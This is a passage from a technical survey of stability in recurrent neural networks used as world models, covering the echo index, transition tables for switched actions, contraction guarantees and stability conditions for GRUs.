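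Starting a bounded network from all possible states also shows that it always has an entire solution. As the starting step moves further into the past, the set of states the network can reach at the present step shrinks or stays the same. The limit of these sets is never empty and contains exactly the states that lie on entire solutions. The limit sets, one for each step, form the global pullback attractor.

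### When the only entire solution is unreliable

Work on reservoir computing, in which a fixed recurrent network drives a trained output layer, has long relied on the echo state property. In the version that Ceni and colleagues use, a network has this property for an input sequence if exactly one entire solution exists. The network's state is then an "echo" of the inputs and does not depend on where the network started. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (2023) also requires the solution to attract all states in the pullback sense, but Ceni and colleagues prove that this follows from uniqueness in a bounded network. *Echoes of the Past* (2025) requires a unique solution for every input sequence and adds a separate property, fading memory, in which the solution depends continuously on the inputs.

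Uniqueness for a single sequence guarantees less than it seems to. Ceni and colleagues take an example from Kloeden and colleagues:

x_{k+1} = tanh(u_k x_k / (1 + |x_k|))

The input u_k is 1/1.5 before step 0 and 1.5 from then on. Each step before step 0 moves the state at least a third of the way to zero. An entire solution, meaning one defined at all past and future steps, has gone through infinitely many such steps by step 0, so it must be zero then and stay there. The network therefore has the echo state property, and the zero solution attracts every state from the past.

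From step 0 on, however, zero is unstable. A network that starts at step −10 in any nonzero state is within 0.02 of zero by step 0, but not exactly at it. The state then moves away and settles near 0.41 or −0.41, depending on its initial sign. Every rollout that a computer can run starts at a finite time, so the starting state still determines the outcome. Such rollouts move away from zero even though it is the one solution that the theory singles out.

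Jaeger showed in 2001 that the unique entire solution also attracts forwards if the property holds for every sequence with values in a closed, bounded set. The example does not meet this stricter condition, because the constant input 1.5 has three entire solutions that each stay at a fixed point.

### Counting stable responses

Ceni and colleagues replace the echo state property with a count of reliable responses. An entire solution is uniformly attracting if, at every step, it has a neighbourhood whose states all converge to it at a rate that does not depend on the starting step. Such a solution attracts both from the past and into the future. The zero solution in the example above is not uniformly attracting, because its neighbours move away after step 0.

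The echo index of an input sequence is n if the network has n uniformly attracting entire solutions that stay at least some fixed distance apart and together attract almost all starting states. States very close to a basin boundary take arbitrarily long to converge, so the definition allows for excluding a region around the boundary whose volume can be made as small as desired. If no such set of solutions exists, the echo index is indefinite.

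For the one-unit network with u = 0, the echo index is 2. The index can differ from the number of attractors of a constant-action map. For example, with a weight of −1.75 the same unit has one attracting cycle, but the cycle's two possible timings are separate entire solutions, so the echo index is again 2. An attracting closed curve or a chaotic attractor makes the index indefinite.

A brief change in the inputs can also make the index indefinite. In the one-unit network, let u be 0 except for a run of steps at −0.5. If the run lasts six steps, the upper solution stays above zero and the echo index is 2. If it lasts seven, that solution crosses below zero. States that start above zero after the run still go to 0.924, but no entire solution attracts them, because none is above zero by then.

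Neither echo index 1 nor the echo state property implies the other. The example of Kloeden and colleagues has the echo state property but no echo index. A network can also have echo index 1 but lack the echo state property, because it has extra entire solutions that attract only a set of zero volume. Almost every initial state of such a network still leads to the same response.

A larger index is not a flaw if the task needs memory. Ceni and colleagues trained a 500-unit network to copy one of two input signals, using brief pulses to indicate which one. When they switched off the pulses and started the network from 100 random states, every run approached one of two moving responses. The responses looked erratic because the signals were, but the starting state eventually affected only which response the network followed. This test used a single signal sequence, so it doesn't show that the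 index is 2 for other sequences.

The boundary between two stable responses also moves. In a two-unit network whose input switches at random between two values, Ceni and colleagues found an unstable response moving between the two stable ones. Two starting states that differed by 10⁻¹¹ both followed the unstable response for about 230 steps before going to opposite stable ones. Comparing the current state with the saddle of the current input would not predict which stable response each would reach.

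### What survives small changes in the action

Ceni and colleagues prove that a stable fixed point turns into a moving attractor when the action varies slightly around a constant value a₀. Suppose that under a₀ every step reduces the distance to h* by at least a factor M < 1, for all states within some radius of h*. Let γ be the furthest that the variation in the action can displace the next state. A state within distance ρ of h* is then within

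Mρ + γ

after one step. If γ is less than (1 − M)ρ, the ball of radius ρ maps into itself under every allowed action. In a small enough ball, each step also brings any two states closer together, at a rate only slightly worse than M. All trajectories in the ball therefore merge into a single entire solution, which stays within γ/(1 − M) of h*.

The argument doesn't depend on the order of the actions, so it holds for every sequence whose values all stay close enough to a₀. If the constant-action map has n such fixed points, each of these sequences has at least n uniformly attracting entire solutions.

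The condition on M is stricter than ordinary stability. It requires the largest singular value of the Jacobian to be below one, and a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) fails this even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. Ceni and colleagues expect the result to hold for any stable fixed point whose Jacobian has no eigenvalue on the unit circle. Measuring distances in a norm adapted to the Jacobian removes the singular-value restriction. Kiers does this for the distant past, when the parameter is still close to its starting value.

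How much actions can vary while the stable responses are guaranteed to persist depends on the network. For x′ = tanh(1.75x + u), the limit is the fold at |u| ≈ 0.362. If |u| stays within some bound below this value, a state that starts above the upper fixed point for the lowest allowed action stays above it, where the map's slope is always below one. The same holds on the negative side, so every such action sequence has at least two stable responses. With a bound of 0.3, the distance between two states in the same region shrinks to at most 0.63 times its previous value at each step.

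When the recurrent weight is close to 1, a much smaller input is enough to remove one of the two stable fixed points. Ceni and colleagues study x′ = tanh(1.01x + wu) with u between −1 and 1, for which the folds are at wu ≈ ±0.0007. For w = 0.0006, a random input sequence had echo index 2. For w = 0.01, their ten starting states converged to one response, which switched between the neighbourhoods of the two former fixed points. For w = 0.05, the single response wandered around zero. Once w is large enough for inputs to pass the folds, the index depends on the particular sequence as well as the range of u. With w = 0.01, for example, a sequence of zeros still has index 2.

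The small-input result is of little use for discrete actions. One-hot vectors for two different actions are √2 apart, so a small neighbourhood of one action contains no other action.

### The density theorem and limited actions

A further theorem of Ceni and colleagues seems to suggest that multiple responses are fragile. It concerns tanh-like networks in which every unit receives some input, and it measures the distance between two input sequences with the product metric,

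d(u, v) = Σ |u_k − v_k| / 2^|k|

where the sum runs over all past and future steps. In this metric, sequences with echo index 1 are dense among all bounded sequences: arbitrarily close to any bounded sequence, there is one with only a single stable response.

The proof keeps the original inputs from step −M to step M and replaces all the others with very large ones. Large inputs saturate the units, so the map shrinks all distances. The large inputs before step −M therefore leave only one possible state at step −M. Whatever happens during the next 2M + 1 steps, the large inputs that follow draw all states together again, so the new sequence has echo index 1. As M grows, the replacements contribute less to the metric distance between the two sequences, however large they are.

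In the one-unit network with weight 1.75, an input must exceed about 2.53 in size to shrink distances everywhere between −1 and 1. Under the product metric, two input sequences that differ by 3 at every step beyond step 30 in both directions are only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ apart. That metric is wrong for a safety question, since an action 31 steps ahead can do as much harm as the next one. Ceni and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for studying the effect of noise, and they recommend the uniform metric, which takes the largest difference at any step. Under the uniform metric, the small-input result ensures that the separate responses persist.

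The theorem requires each input sequence to be bounded but sets no common bound for all sequences, so the proof can use inputs as large as it needs. A limited action set may not contain such inputs. If u must stay between −0.3 and 0.3 in the one-unit network, the conclusion is false. Every allowed sequence has at least two stable responses, so none has echo index 1. The conclusion also fails for the two-unit network of Ceni and colleagues, which receives only the inputs (0.25, 0.15) and (−0.25, −0.15). They prove that every sequence of these two inputs has two uniformly attracting entire solutions, one with the second unit above 0.54 and one with it below −0.54.

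The proof can still work when actions are bounded. If u can range from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, u = −0.5 can replace the large inputs. Under that constant action, every state converges to −0.976, which erases the past before the window and merges all trajectories after it. The same argument applies to any action set containing an action that, when held constant, sends every state to a single stable fixed point. A repeating pattern of actions with the same effect also works.

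A large input to a GRU can push the update gates towards 1 instead of saturating the proposed state, and the network then keeps its old state almost unchanged. A strong action therefore doesn't necessarily reset a world model.

Under weaker assumptions than earlier work, Ortega and Rossmannek (2025) prove in *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* that fading memory and a stable number of solutions hold for generic inputs, whatever the network's design. They point out that the earlier results on the echo index relied on contraction. A generic property can still fail for particular sequences, and a planner that searches thousands of candidates for the highest predicted reward does not choose generic ones. In the one-unit network with |u| ≤ 0.3, the state stays in whichever of the two regions it starts in under every allowed sequence, because each allowed action maps each region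 into itself.

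## Switching between discrete actions: order and repetition

If an agent chooses from a finite list of actions, its world model has one constant-action map for each action (f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on), and an action sequence only determines which map acts at each step. In *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, Ashwin and Ceni study this kind of switching for recurrent networks in general. They ask what the stable fixed points and basins of the separate maps imply about the echo index of a sequence, which is the number of stable responses to it.

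### The transition table

Suppose the state has settled at a stable fixed point of one map when the action changes. That point lies in the basin of some stable fixed point of the new map, and the state settles at this new fixed point if the new action lasts. Ashwin and Ceni define P(i, j, k) as the index of the stable fixed point of map k whose basin contains stable fixed point j of map i. They assume that each map has finitely many stable fixed points, that their basins cover all states except a set of zero volume, and that no stable fixed point of one map lies on a basin boundary of another.

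The one-unit network x′ = tanh(1.75x + u) meets these assumptions for the three actions u = 0, −0.5 and 0.5. It has four resting states in total, and the rule P becomes a table:

| Current resting state | Next action 0 | Next action −0.5 | Next action 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.924 (action 0) | 0.924 | −0.976 | 0.976 |
| −0.924 (action 0) | −0.924 | −0.976 | 0.976 |
| −0.976 (action −0.5) | −0.924 | −0.976 | 0.976 |
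| 0.976 (action 0.5) | 0.924 | −0.976 | 0.976 |

Such a table is a finite-state machine. Its states are the rows, its inputs are the actions, and each entry gives the next state. This machine stores one bit. The actions 0.5 and −0.5 write the bit, and the action 0 preserves it.

Such a table can't describe a machine that has to cycle under a constant action, because once the state has settled under an action, repeating that action changes nothing. The lamp with one button has to cycle, and so does addition modulo N, which Ceni and colleagues give as a task that needs several stable responses. If the input is 1 at every step, the running total cycles through N values. Extending the table to cycles is difficult because, as Ashwin and Ceni point out, one attractor of the old map may have points in several basins of the new one. Which attractor the state reaches then depends on when the action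 switches.

### How long each action has to last

The one-unit network's stored bit follows the table whenever each run of −0.5 or 0.5 lasts at least eight steps, but shorter runs can fail. A state at 0.924 needs seven steps at −0.5 to cross zero, and a state that starts at 0.976 is still at 0.07 after seven steps and needs an eighth. Eight steps at −0.5 make every state between −1 and 1 negative, and by symmetry eight steps at 0.5 make every such state positive. Runs of 0 can be as short as one step, because that action never changes the sign of the state.

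Ashwin and Ceni prove that a sufficient run length always exists under their assumptions. They draw a ball around every stable fixed point, small enough to lie entirely inside the basins that the table assigns to its centre. Every state in the ball then converges to the next fixed point in the table, so after some number of steps the whole ball has moved into the next ball and shrunk by a chosen factor. There are finitely many combinations of fixed point and action, so one number, m_min, is large enough for all of them. If every run of every action lasts at least m_min steps, each ball keeps mapping into the next one given by the table, and the repeated shrinking leaves a single entire solution inside the balls.

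The proof doesn't show how large m_min is. It can be large if a fixed point of one action lies close to a basin boundary of another, or if the state has to pass a slow point on the way.

The two theorems below use attractor sequences, the lists of fixed points that the table generates for a given action sequence over all past and future steps.

The first result is that an action sequence with E distinct attractor sequences has an echo index of at least E if all runs last at least m_min steps. E should count only attractor sequences that never merge, because the definition of the echo index requires stable responses to stay a minimum distance apart. In the one-unit network, constant action 0 has two attractor sequences, one at 0.924 and one at −0.924.

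The second theorem shows that if one of the maps has a single fixed point that attracts every state, there is a run length for which the echo index is exactly one. A long run of that action brings all states into one small ball, and they follow the table together from then on. The action −0.5 does this in the one-unit network. The action must keep recurring, because a sequence that never uses it can still have several responses. The gaps between runs of the action must also stay bounded, or states in different basins could take arbitrarily long to merge and the convergence would not be uniform.

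For a world model, both theorems apply only if something forces the agent to hold each action long enough. A planner that may change the action at every step doesn't meet this condition.

### Thirty repetitions in a two-unit network

Ashwin and Ceni illustrate the theorems with a network of two units that don't influence each other:

x′ = ¾x + ¼ tanh(Wx + u)

The units have self-weights of 1/2 and 7/4. The factor ¼ is the leak rate, which slows the network just as a GRU update gate fixed at ¾ would. The two actions have inputs (0.25, 0.05) and (−0.25, −0.5).

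The first unit has one resting state under each action, so only the second unit can store anything. Under the first action, the second unit has stable fixed points at 0.933 and −0.914, with the basin boundary at −0.067. Under the second action, it is the earlier one-unit network at u = −0.5, slowed by the leak, and its only fixed point is at −0.976. In the table, the second action takes every starting state to −0.976, and the first action then takes it to −0.914. Repeating the second action enough times therefore erases a memory stored at 0.933, and neither action can restore it.

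Ashwin and Ceni report that about 30 repetitions of the second action move the whole upper region below the boundary. Iterating the map confirms this. A state at the top, x = 1, takes 29 steps to cross the boundary, and a state at the upper resting point takes 27.

The passage-time formula for a vanished fold gives a longer time. The second action is 0.138 past the fold, so the formula gives 10.5 steps without the leak and 42 with it. The formula covers the whole journey past the slow point, including the approach to the new resting state, but the memory is lost as soon as the state crosses −0.067. Limiting the integral to the part between 1 and −0.067 removes the difference:

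(4/√(mc)) × [arctan(y₁√(c/m)) − arctan(y₂√(c/m))] ≈ 28.6 steps

Here y₁ = 0.345 and y₂ = −0.721 are the distances of the two end points from the place where the fixed points merged, and m = 0.0787 and c = 1.146 are the constants of the reduced equation without the leak. The full 42 steps are a fair estimate of the settling time, since the unit takes about 46 steps to get from the upper resting point to within 0.01 of −0.976.

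Whether shorter runs erase the memory depends on how the actions are arranged. For example, a 50-step sequence with 30 steps of the second action and 20 of the first erases the upper memory if the 30 steps come in one run. If they instead come in two runs of 15, each followed by 10 steps of the first action, the second unit stays above 0.5, even if the pattern repeats forever.

### Counting responses in simulations

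Ashwin and Ceni tested how the echo index depends on run lengths by running the two-unit network on random action sequences. They varied the minimum run length of the first action and the maximum run length of the second. After reaching its minimum length, a run of the first action continued with probability 0.9 at each step, up to 40 steps. A run of the second action could be as short as one step and continued with probability 0.95. They started the network from 50 states spread evenly over the state space and counted the groups of final states with a clustering algorithm.

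The count depended on how long they ran the network:

| Steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | the states have often not yet gathered into one or two groups |
| 1,000 | one or two groups, but sometimes two where the true index is one |
| 2,000 | a fairly clear boundary between index one and index two |

Short simulations overestimate the number of responses because the states need time to converge and the sequence needs time to produce the run of actions that merges them. If the maximum run length allows it, a run of the second action reaches 27 steps with probability 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. A sequence of 100 steps contains only a few runs, so it may well contain none that long, leaving two groups that a later run would merge.

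Simulation can therefore make a memory look more secure than it is. With actions chosen by coin flip, the first run of 27 would take about 270 million steps to appear on average, but a planner could produce one in its next 27 steps.

When the maximum run was longer than 30 steps, Ashwin and Ceni always found an index of one in long enough simulations. Below 30, the index also depended on the first action, and short runs of that action could lead to an index of one because the state had too little time to recover. Ashwin and Ceni also tested periodic sequences, which alternate the shortest allowed run of the first action with the longest allowed run of the second. These gave a sharp boundary between the two index values, and they conjecture that the random sequences approach the same boundary as the simulations get longer.

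### Attractors that only alternation creates

The first theorem gives a lower bound because switching can create attractors that no single map has. Ashwin and Ceni construct an extreme case from the function

f(x) = x + x² sin(π/x) for x between −1 and 1, with f(0) = 0

Outside this interval, f continues as a straight line with slope ½ on each side. The two actions shift f in different ways:

f₀(x) = f(x) + 1 and f₁(x) = f(x − 1)

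Each map has exactly one fixed point, which attracts every state. The fixed point is 3 for f₀ and −2 for f₁ (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives −2). The transition table therefore has only one attractor sequence for each action sequence.

When the actions alternate, applying f₀ and then f₁ takes the state x to f(f(x)), because the two shifts cancel. The function f has a fixed point at 1/n for every nonzero integer n. When n is even, the slope there is 1 − π, or about −2.14, so nearby states jump from one side of 1/n to the other and move away. For large even n, they settle into a two-step cycle around 1/n. Each point of this cycle is therefore an attracting fixed point of f(f(x)), and there are infinitely many such points. One is at about 0.004986, just below 1/200. A state that starts there goes to 1.005011 under f₀ and back to 0.004986 under f₁, and it never comes near 3 or −2.

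Even the two resting states lead to different outcomes. A state that starts at 3 and receives f₁, f₀, f₁ and so on approaches an alternation between 1 and 2, while one that starts at −2 and receives f₀ first approaches an alternation between −1 and 0.

The second theorem still holds, so only one response remains if each action is repeated enough times in a row. Numerical simulations by Ashwin and Ceni suggest that two repetitions of each action are enough, and that only strict alternation allows more than one response.

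Infinitely many attractors require a function that oscillates infinitely often near zero, but a tanh unit can show the same effect on a smaller scale. In x′ = tanh(1.75x + u), the actions u = 0.4 and u = −0.4 both lie beyond the folds at ±0.362, so each has a single fixed point that attracts every state. Yet when the two actions alternate, the network has two stable responses. The state alternates between 0.956 and 0.855 in one, and between −0.956 and −0.855 in the other. Each action starts to pull the state towards its own end of the range, but the next action reverses the movement before the state passes the slow point. If each action lasts 20 steps instead, every state ends a run of −0.4 below −0.95 and a run of 0.4 above 0.95, and only one response remains.

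Listing the fixed points for each action separately would therefore reveal no memory in this unit, although the unit can store a bit for as long as the actions alternate. Computing the fixed points or eigenvalues more precisely wouldn't help, because the attractors that appear under alternation aren't fixed points of either action's map. An analyst can find them by treating "0.4, then −0.4" as a single action and searching for fixed points of the combined map. But each longer pattern requires its own search, and ten actions give 100,000 possible five-step patterns. The method also can't be applied to sequences that never repeat, because they have no combined map to search.

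### Switching memories with short pulses

A transition table describes actions that last long enough for the state to approach those actions' fixed points. A brief pulse can also switch a memory if the state is in another basin when the pulse ends. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) study this in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, using the two-bit flip-flop task. The input is usually zero, but at each step there is a 10% chance of a pulse of 1 or −1 on one of two channels. The network has to output the sign of the latest pulse on each channel, which requires four memories. Of the 20 combinations of memory and input, eight should change the output.

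When a network solves the task, they describe it as an excitable network attractor, a directed graph whose nodes are the stable fixed points under zero input and whose edges are the switches that a large enough disturbance can cause. The excitability threshold of an edge from p to q is the distance from p to the nearest part of q's basin. They also define an input-driven threshold, because inputs can't push the state in every direction. This threshold considers only the states that the network can reach from p in one step under an allowed input, so it is at least as large as the ordinary threshold.

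Their smallest hand-built network has two units, each with a weight of 3 to itself, and a pulse adds 6 or −6 to one unit's input. Without coupling between the units, each follows x′ = tanh(3x + s), where s is the input. The input needed to flip a unit from its positive memory to its negative one depends on how long it lasts:

| Duration of the input | Size needed to flip the bit |
|---|---|
| one step | 2.98 |
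| two steps | 2.11 |
| as long as necessary | 1.30 |

The last value is the fold, where the positive fixed point disappears. An input of −2 is past the fold, but a single pulse of it only lowers the state to 0.76, and the state then recovers. We would therefore classify this input as erasing the memory if we analyzed it as a constant input, but as harmless if we analyzed it as a single pulse.

Coupling makes some memories easier to erase than others. A positive weight between the units favours equal bits. In the version Ceni and colleagues measured, a disturbance of 0.49 can move the network from a memory with unequal bits to one with equal bits, while the reverse takes 1.39. Flipping two equal bits at once takes 1.42. As the coupling increases, the smallest threshold falls, and the memories with unequal bits disappear at a weight of about 1.4. Pairing each of these units with a second one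 lets the designer adjust the thresholds. In this four-unit network, all the switches the task requires have a threshold of about 0.83, and the unwanted ones have a threshold of about 1.19.

Ceni and colleagues then extracted such graphs from trained networks of 500 units. They located the fixed points by minimising the speed function, measured how pulses displace the state near each stable point, and ran the network from a grid of starting states laid out along the directions of those displacements. The stable points lie almost exactly in a plane, and the state spends most of its time near that plane. But pulses push the state out of the plane, and switching involves three dimensions, so an analysis confined to the plane would miss the movement that changes the memory.

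One network had a low average error but two stable fixed points that the task doesn't need. Around step 13,200 of a test, the state entered the basin of one of them, and the output was about (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1). The average error revealed little about these extra fixed points, but the graph showed them and the switch that led to the mistake.

Two other networks had nearly the same training error, about 10⁻⁴, but differed in how much noise they tolerated. The performance of one, whose graph included two unwanted switches, broke down at a noise level of 0.08, while the performance of the other, whose graph had none, held until 0.14. With only two networks, the comparison illustrates the link between thresholds and robustness but doesn't establish its strength. The paper also acknowledges that the grid can miss small basins, so an input could still cause a switch that the graph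 doesn't show.

The graph also assumes that the state has time to settle between pulses. In this task, one pulse in ten comes directly after another. This isn't a problem for the two-unit network, which settles within a step or two, but a slow network could receive the second pulse while its state is still close to a basin boundary.

### Building in a transition table and extracting one

Some networks are built to follow a chosen table. *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ashwin and Postlethwaite, 2020) gives a method for turning any directed graph into a network of differential equations. The state spends long periods near the nodes and moves rapidly between them. Depending on the parameters, it moves either spontaneously or only when an input or noise exceeds a threshold, which the designer can make as small as desired.

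*Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (2022) makes the timing of inputs less critical by splitting each transition into two stages. The first stimulus moves the network from the old state to an intermediate one, and the second moves it to the new state. The intermediate state is also an attractor, so the network can stay there until the second stimulus arrives.

When a network has learned its behaviour from data, the analyst has to extract the table. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, defines what an exact match requires. Two hidden states count as the same machine state only if they produce the same outputs for every sequence of input symbols. If a symbol leaves a machine state unchanged, the network's map for that symbol must send the whole corresponding region of hidden states into itself. This condition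 has no minimum run length, so it is stricter than Ashwin and Ceni's, which only concerns small balls around fixed points.

In experiments, Tiňo and colleagues approximated these regions by covering the state space with a grid and grouping the points that gave the same outputs for a finite set of test sequences. Points in the same group can still give different outputs for longer sequences. They also examined networks that behave correctly on short sequences but poorly on long ones. A region in such a network may act like a machine state at first, but states gradually leave it as the same symbol repeats. One can still extract the correct machine from such a network, even though the network itself stops following it on long sequences.

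## Guarantees for every action sequence by contraction

If every admissible action maps the same region of hidden states into itself, a state that starts in that region stays there, whatever the order or timing of the actions. Ceni and colleagues prove that when every action also brings states in the region closer together, each action sequence has exactly one stable response there.

### The contraction theorem

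Let Q be a closed and bounded region of hidden states, and let the norm of a matrix be the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The theorem has three conditions:

- Q is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its states.
- Every admissible action maps Q into itself.
- At every state in Q and for every admissible action, the norm of the Jacobian is at most μ, where μ is below 1.

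Each admissible action sequence then has exactly one entire solution in Q. The proof takes four steps.

1. Apply the same action to two states in Q. The line between them lies in Q, so the map shortens every small piece of it by a factor of at most μ. The next states are therefore at most μ times as far apart as the old ones.
2. The next states are again in Q, so the same argument works for the next action, whatever it is. After k steps the distance is at most μᵏD, where D is the diameter of Q.
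3. Choose a step n and start the network from every state in Q, m steps earlier. The states it can reach at step n form a closed set with a diameter of at most μᵐD. Starting one step earlier gives a set inside this one, because the extra step only maps Q into itself. As m grows, the sets shrink to a single state h_n.
4. The action at step n sends h_n to h_{n+1}, so these states form an entire solution. Any other entire solution in Q would have to pass through the same shrinking sets, so it must be the same solution.

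Every other trajectory in Q approaches this solution at a rate that doesn't depend on when the trajectory starts (step 2), so the solution is uniformly attracting as long as it stays away from the edge of Q.

### Two contracting intervals in the one-unit network

The network x′ = tanh(1.75x + u) with |u| ≤ 0.3 meets these conditions in two separate regions. Under every allowed action, a state that starts above 0.801 (the upper fixed point for u = −0.3) stays above it, and a state that starts below 0.963 (the upper fixed point for u = 0.3) stays below it.

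The map contracts the interval between these values by the factor of 0.63 found earlier, which is its slope at x = 0.801 and u = −0.3. By symmetry, it contracts the interval from −0.963 to −0.801 by the same factor. The theorem therefore gives every allowed sequence exactly one entire solution in each interval. Each sequence has at least two stable responses, since the theorem does not rule out others outside the intervals.

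Under a constant u = −0.3, the upper solution lies exactly on the edge of its interval. Widening the interval to [0.79, 0.97] avoids this, and every allowed action still maps the interval into itself, with a contraction factor of 0.65.

The union of the two intervals shows why Q has to be convex. The union is closed, every allowed action maps it into itself, and the slope is at most 0.63 everywhere in it. But it contains two entire solutions for each action sequence, because the line segment between a positive and a negative state passes through zero, where the map pushes states apart.

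If the bound on |u| rises to 0.35, the contraction factor becomes 0.83. The factor reaches 1 at the fold, so the guarantee ends there too. Tests of this kind don't usually match the fold so closely.

*Local input-output stability of recurrent networks with time-varying weights* (Steil, 2000) gives a similar regional guarantee for continuous-time networks with several attractors. Steil's method sets limits on the inputs that keep the state within a region around one chosen equilibrium. He applied it to a trained 20-neuron network in which 19 neurons rest deep in saturation, at absolute values above 4.7. Their outputs hardly change when the state moves, so fairly large inputs are safe, and all the inputs in his experiment stayed within the limits. The method also allows the weights to vary within bounds, for example because of noise.

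### When the whole state space contracts

For the tanh network h′ = tanh(Wh + Va + b), the Jacobian is diag(ψ)W, where ψ_i is the slope of tanh at unit i. No slope exceeds 1, so the norm of the Jacobian is at most ‖W‖. If ‖W‖ is below 1, Q can be the whole cube of states between −1 and 1, and the theorem applies to every action sequence, however large the actions are. Each sequence then has a single stable response, so its echo index is 1.

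Ceni and colleagues extend this condition in two ways. If the network keeps a share 1 − α of its old state at each step, the contraction factor μ becomes 1 − α(1 − μ). With μ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the new factor is 0.98, so the network still contracts, but about ten times more slowly. If the network's output feeds back into its next update, W must include the feedback path. An imagined rollout of an RSSM has such a path, because the latent predicted from h enters the next update of h.

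The condition ‖W‖ < 1 also excludes many large networks that forget their starting state. For a large matrix of independent random weights with mean zero, the norm is about twice the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue. A network with these weights therefore fails the condition once that magnitude reaches about 0.5, although the state at zero stays stable until it reaches 1.

Their large-input result needs no condition on W. Strong inputs saturate the tanh units, and if this happens in all of them the whole cube contracts. Let w_j be the input weights of unit j and θ_j the angle between w_j and the input u. The unit receives

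|w_j · u| = ‖w_j‖ ‖u‖ |cos θ_j|

which can be small for a huge input if u is nearly perpendicular to w_j. Ceni and colleagues therefore exclude a thin wedge of directions for each unit by requiring |cos θ_j| to be at least some ε. The input size they need grows as 1/ε.

Two copies of the one-unit network, each with its own input, show why the excluded directions matter. The input (1000, 0.2) saturates the first unit, but the second receives only 0.2, which is too small to reach its fold, so it still stores a bit.

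A random input rarely falls into the excluded wedges, since their share of all directions is proportional to ε, but a large network has many wedges, one for each unit. If 8,192 tanh units have input weights in random directions in a six-dimensional action space, the smallest |cos θ_j| for a typical action is about 0.00007. To saturate that unit, the action has to be about 14,000 times as large as one that points along the unit's weights, and most world models have no actions that large.

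### Weighted norms

A network that fails the norm test can sometimes still be shown to contract if distance is measured differently. This works for the earlier tanh network whose W has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), because the large weight only passes differences from the second unit to the first, where they decay.

If we multiply differences in the second unit by 10 before measuring distance, the weight of 2 becomes 0.2. The rescaled matrix has norm 0.61, so each step multiplies the rescaled distance between two states by at most 0.61. In the original units, distances may grow at first, but after k steps they are at most 10 × 0.61ᵏ times the initial distance.

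Rescaling each unit separately works for every action because the slopes ψ_i also act on each unit separately, so the two don't interfere. A weighting that mixes units can give a better factor for one Jacobian, but the analyst then has to check it against every combination of slopes. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) gives a computable test for a generic class of recurrent networks. A network passes if certain positive constants satisfy a set of matrix inequalities.

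### The joint spectral radius

One action's update may contract in a norm where another's does not. For example, suppose a linear model has two actions, with updates h′ = Ah + c₁ and h′ = Bh + c₂, where A has rows (0.5, p) and (0, 0.5), and B has rows (0.5, 0) and (q, 0.5). Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0.5 for any p and q, so each action, held constant, has a single fixed point that attracts every state.

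If p = q = 2, the product AB has an eigenvalue of 4.49. Alternating the two actions therefore multiplies some differences between states by 4.49 every two steps, and the state grows without bound from almost every starting point. Testing only constant actions would miss this instability, because the model is stable when either action is repeated forever.

The joint spectral radius is the fastest growth rate per step that any order of the matrices can produce. For a set of matrices M₁, M₂ and so on, it is

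ρ = lim (largest norm of any product of k matrices from the set)^(1/k) as k → ∞

If ρ is below 1, differences shrink to zero under every action sequence. For matrix products of a fixed length k, the kth root of the largest norm is an upper bound on ρ, and the kth root of the largest eigenvalue magnitude is a lower bound.

Checking longer products can therefore establish contraction when checking single steps does not. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, A has a norm of 1.04, so the one-step test fails. But the largest norm among the four products of length two (AA, AB, BA and BB) is 0.87, so any two steps shrink all distances to at most 0.87 times their old value. A weighted norm that stretches the second coordinate by 1.63 gives a stronger guarantee, because both matrices then have a norm of 0.80. No other norm can improve on this, since AB has an eigenvalue of 0.80².

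The same idea applies to tanh networks. For two states under the same action, the difference d between them becomes exactly

d′ = diag(s)Wd

where each s_i lies between 0 and 1. If the joint spectral radius of all these matrices is below 1, the network forgets its starting state under every action sequence. It is enough to check the matrices whose s_i are all either 0 or 1, since the norm of a product is largest at such corners. But n units have 2ⁿ corners, so for large networks a weighted norm is the more practical choice.

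### Conditions for GRUs and LSTMs

Control engineers use a closely related property, incremental input-to-state stability. Two runs of a network may start in different states and receive different actions. The property requires the distance between them at step k to satisfy

‖h_k − h̃_k‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h̃_0‖, k) + γ(largest difference between the actions)

where β falls to zero as k grows, and γ is zero when the actions agree. Two runs with the same actions therefore converge, and two runs with slightly different actions stay close.

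Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derive a condition for GRUs whose inputs lie between −1 and 1. In the notation used here for the GRU, it is

‖W_h‖(r̄ + ¼‖W_r‖) + (1 + s̄)‖W_g‖ / (4(1 − ḡ)) < 1

Here ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and r̄, ḡ and s̄ are upper bounds on the reset gate, the update gate and the size of the proposed state. The condition comes from splitting the difference between two next states into three parts. The first is the difference between the current states times the gate value g, the second is the difference between the proposed states times 1 − g, and the third comes from the difference in their gate values. The ¼ is the maximum slope of σ, the function used in the gates.

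The last term makes the condition hard to meet. If the update gate can reach 0.99, this term is at least 25‖W_g‖, so the condition can hold only if the update gate barely depends on the hidden state. Row sums also grow with the size of the network. A random orthogonal matrix, a common starting point for recurrent weights, preserves the length of every vector, but the absolute values in one of its rows typically add up to about 2 for 7 units and about 26 for 1,024.

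Bonassi and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated system of four connected water tanks, using GRUs with three layers of seven units. In a GRU trained without enforcing the condition, the left-hand side exceeded 1 by more than 3,000. Adding a penalty for violations produced a GRU that met the condition, with a fit of 97.05%, compared with 97.21% without the penalty. The main drawback was longer training, which took 640 passes through the data instead of 383.

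The first GRU could still have been stable despite the large excess, because the test is sufficient but not necessary and assumes that every gate takes its worst value at once. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) also calls these conditions conservative, because they rely on worst-case norms and on slope bounds that hold everywhere.

More recent work finds the same gap between ordinary training and the conditions. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, study a simplified GRU in which a single gate f does the work of both gates:

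h′ = (1 − f) ⊙ h + f ⊙ tanh(U_h v + W_h(f ⊙ h) + b)

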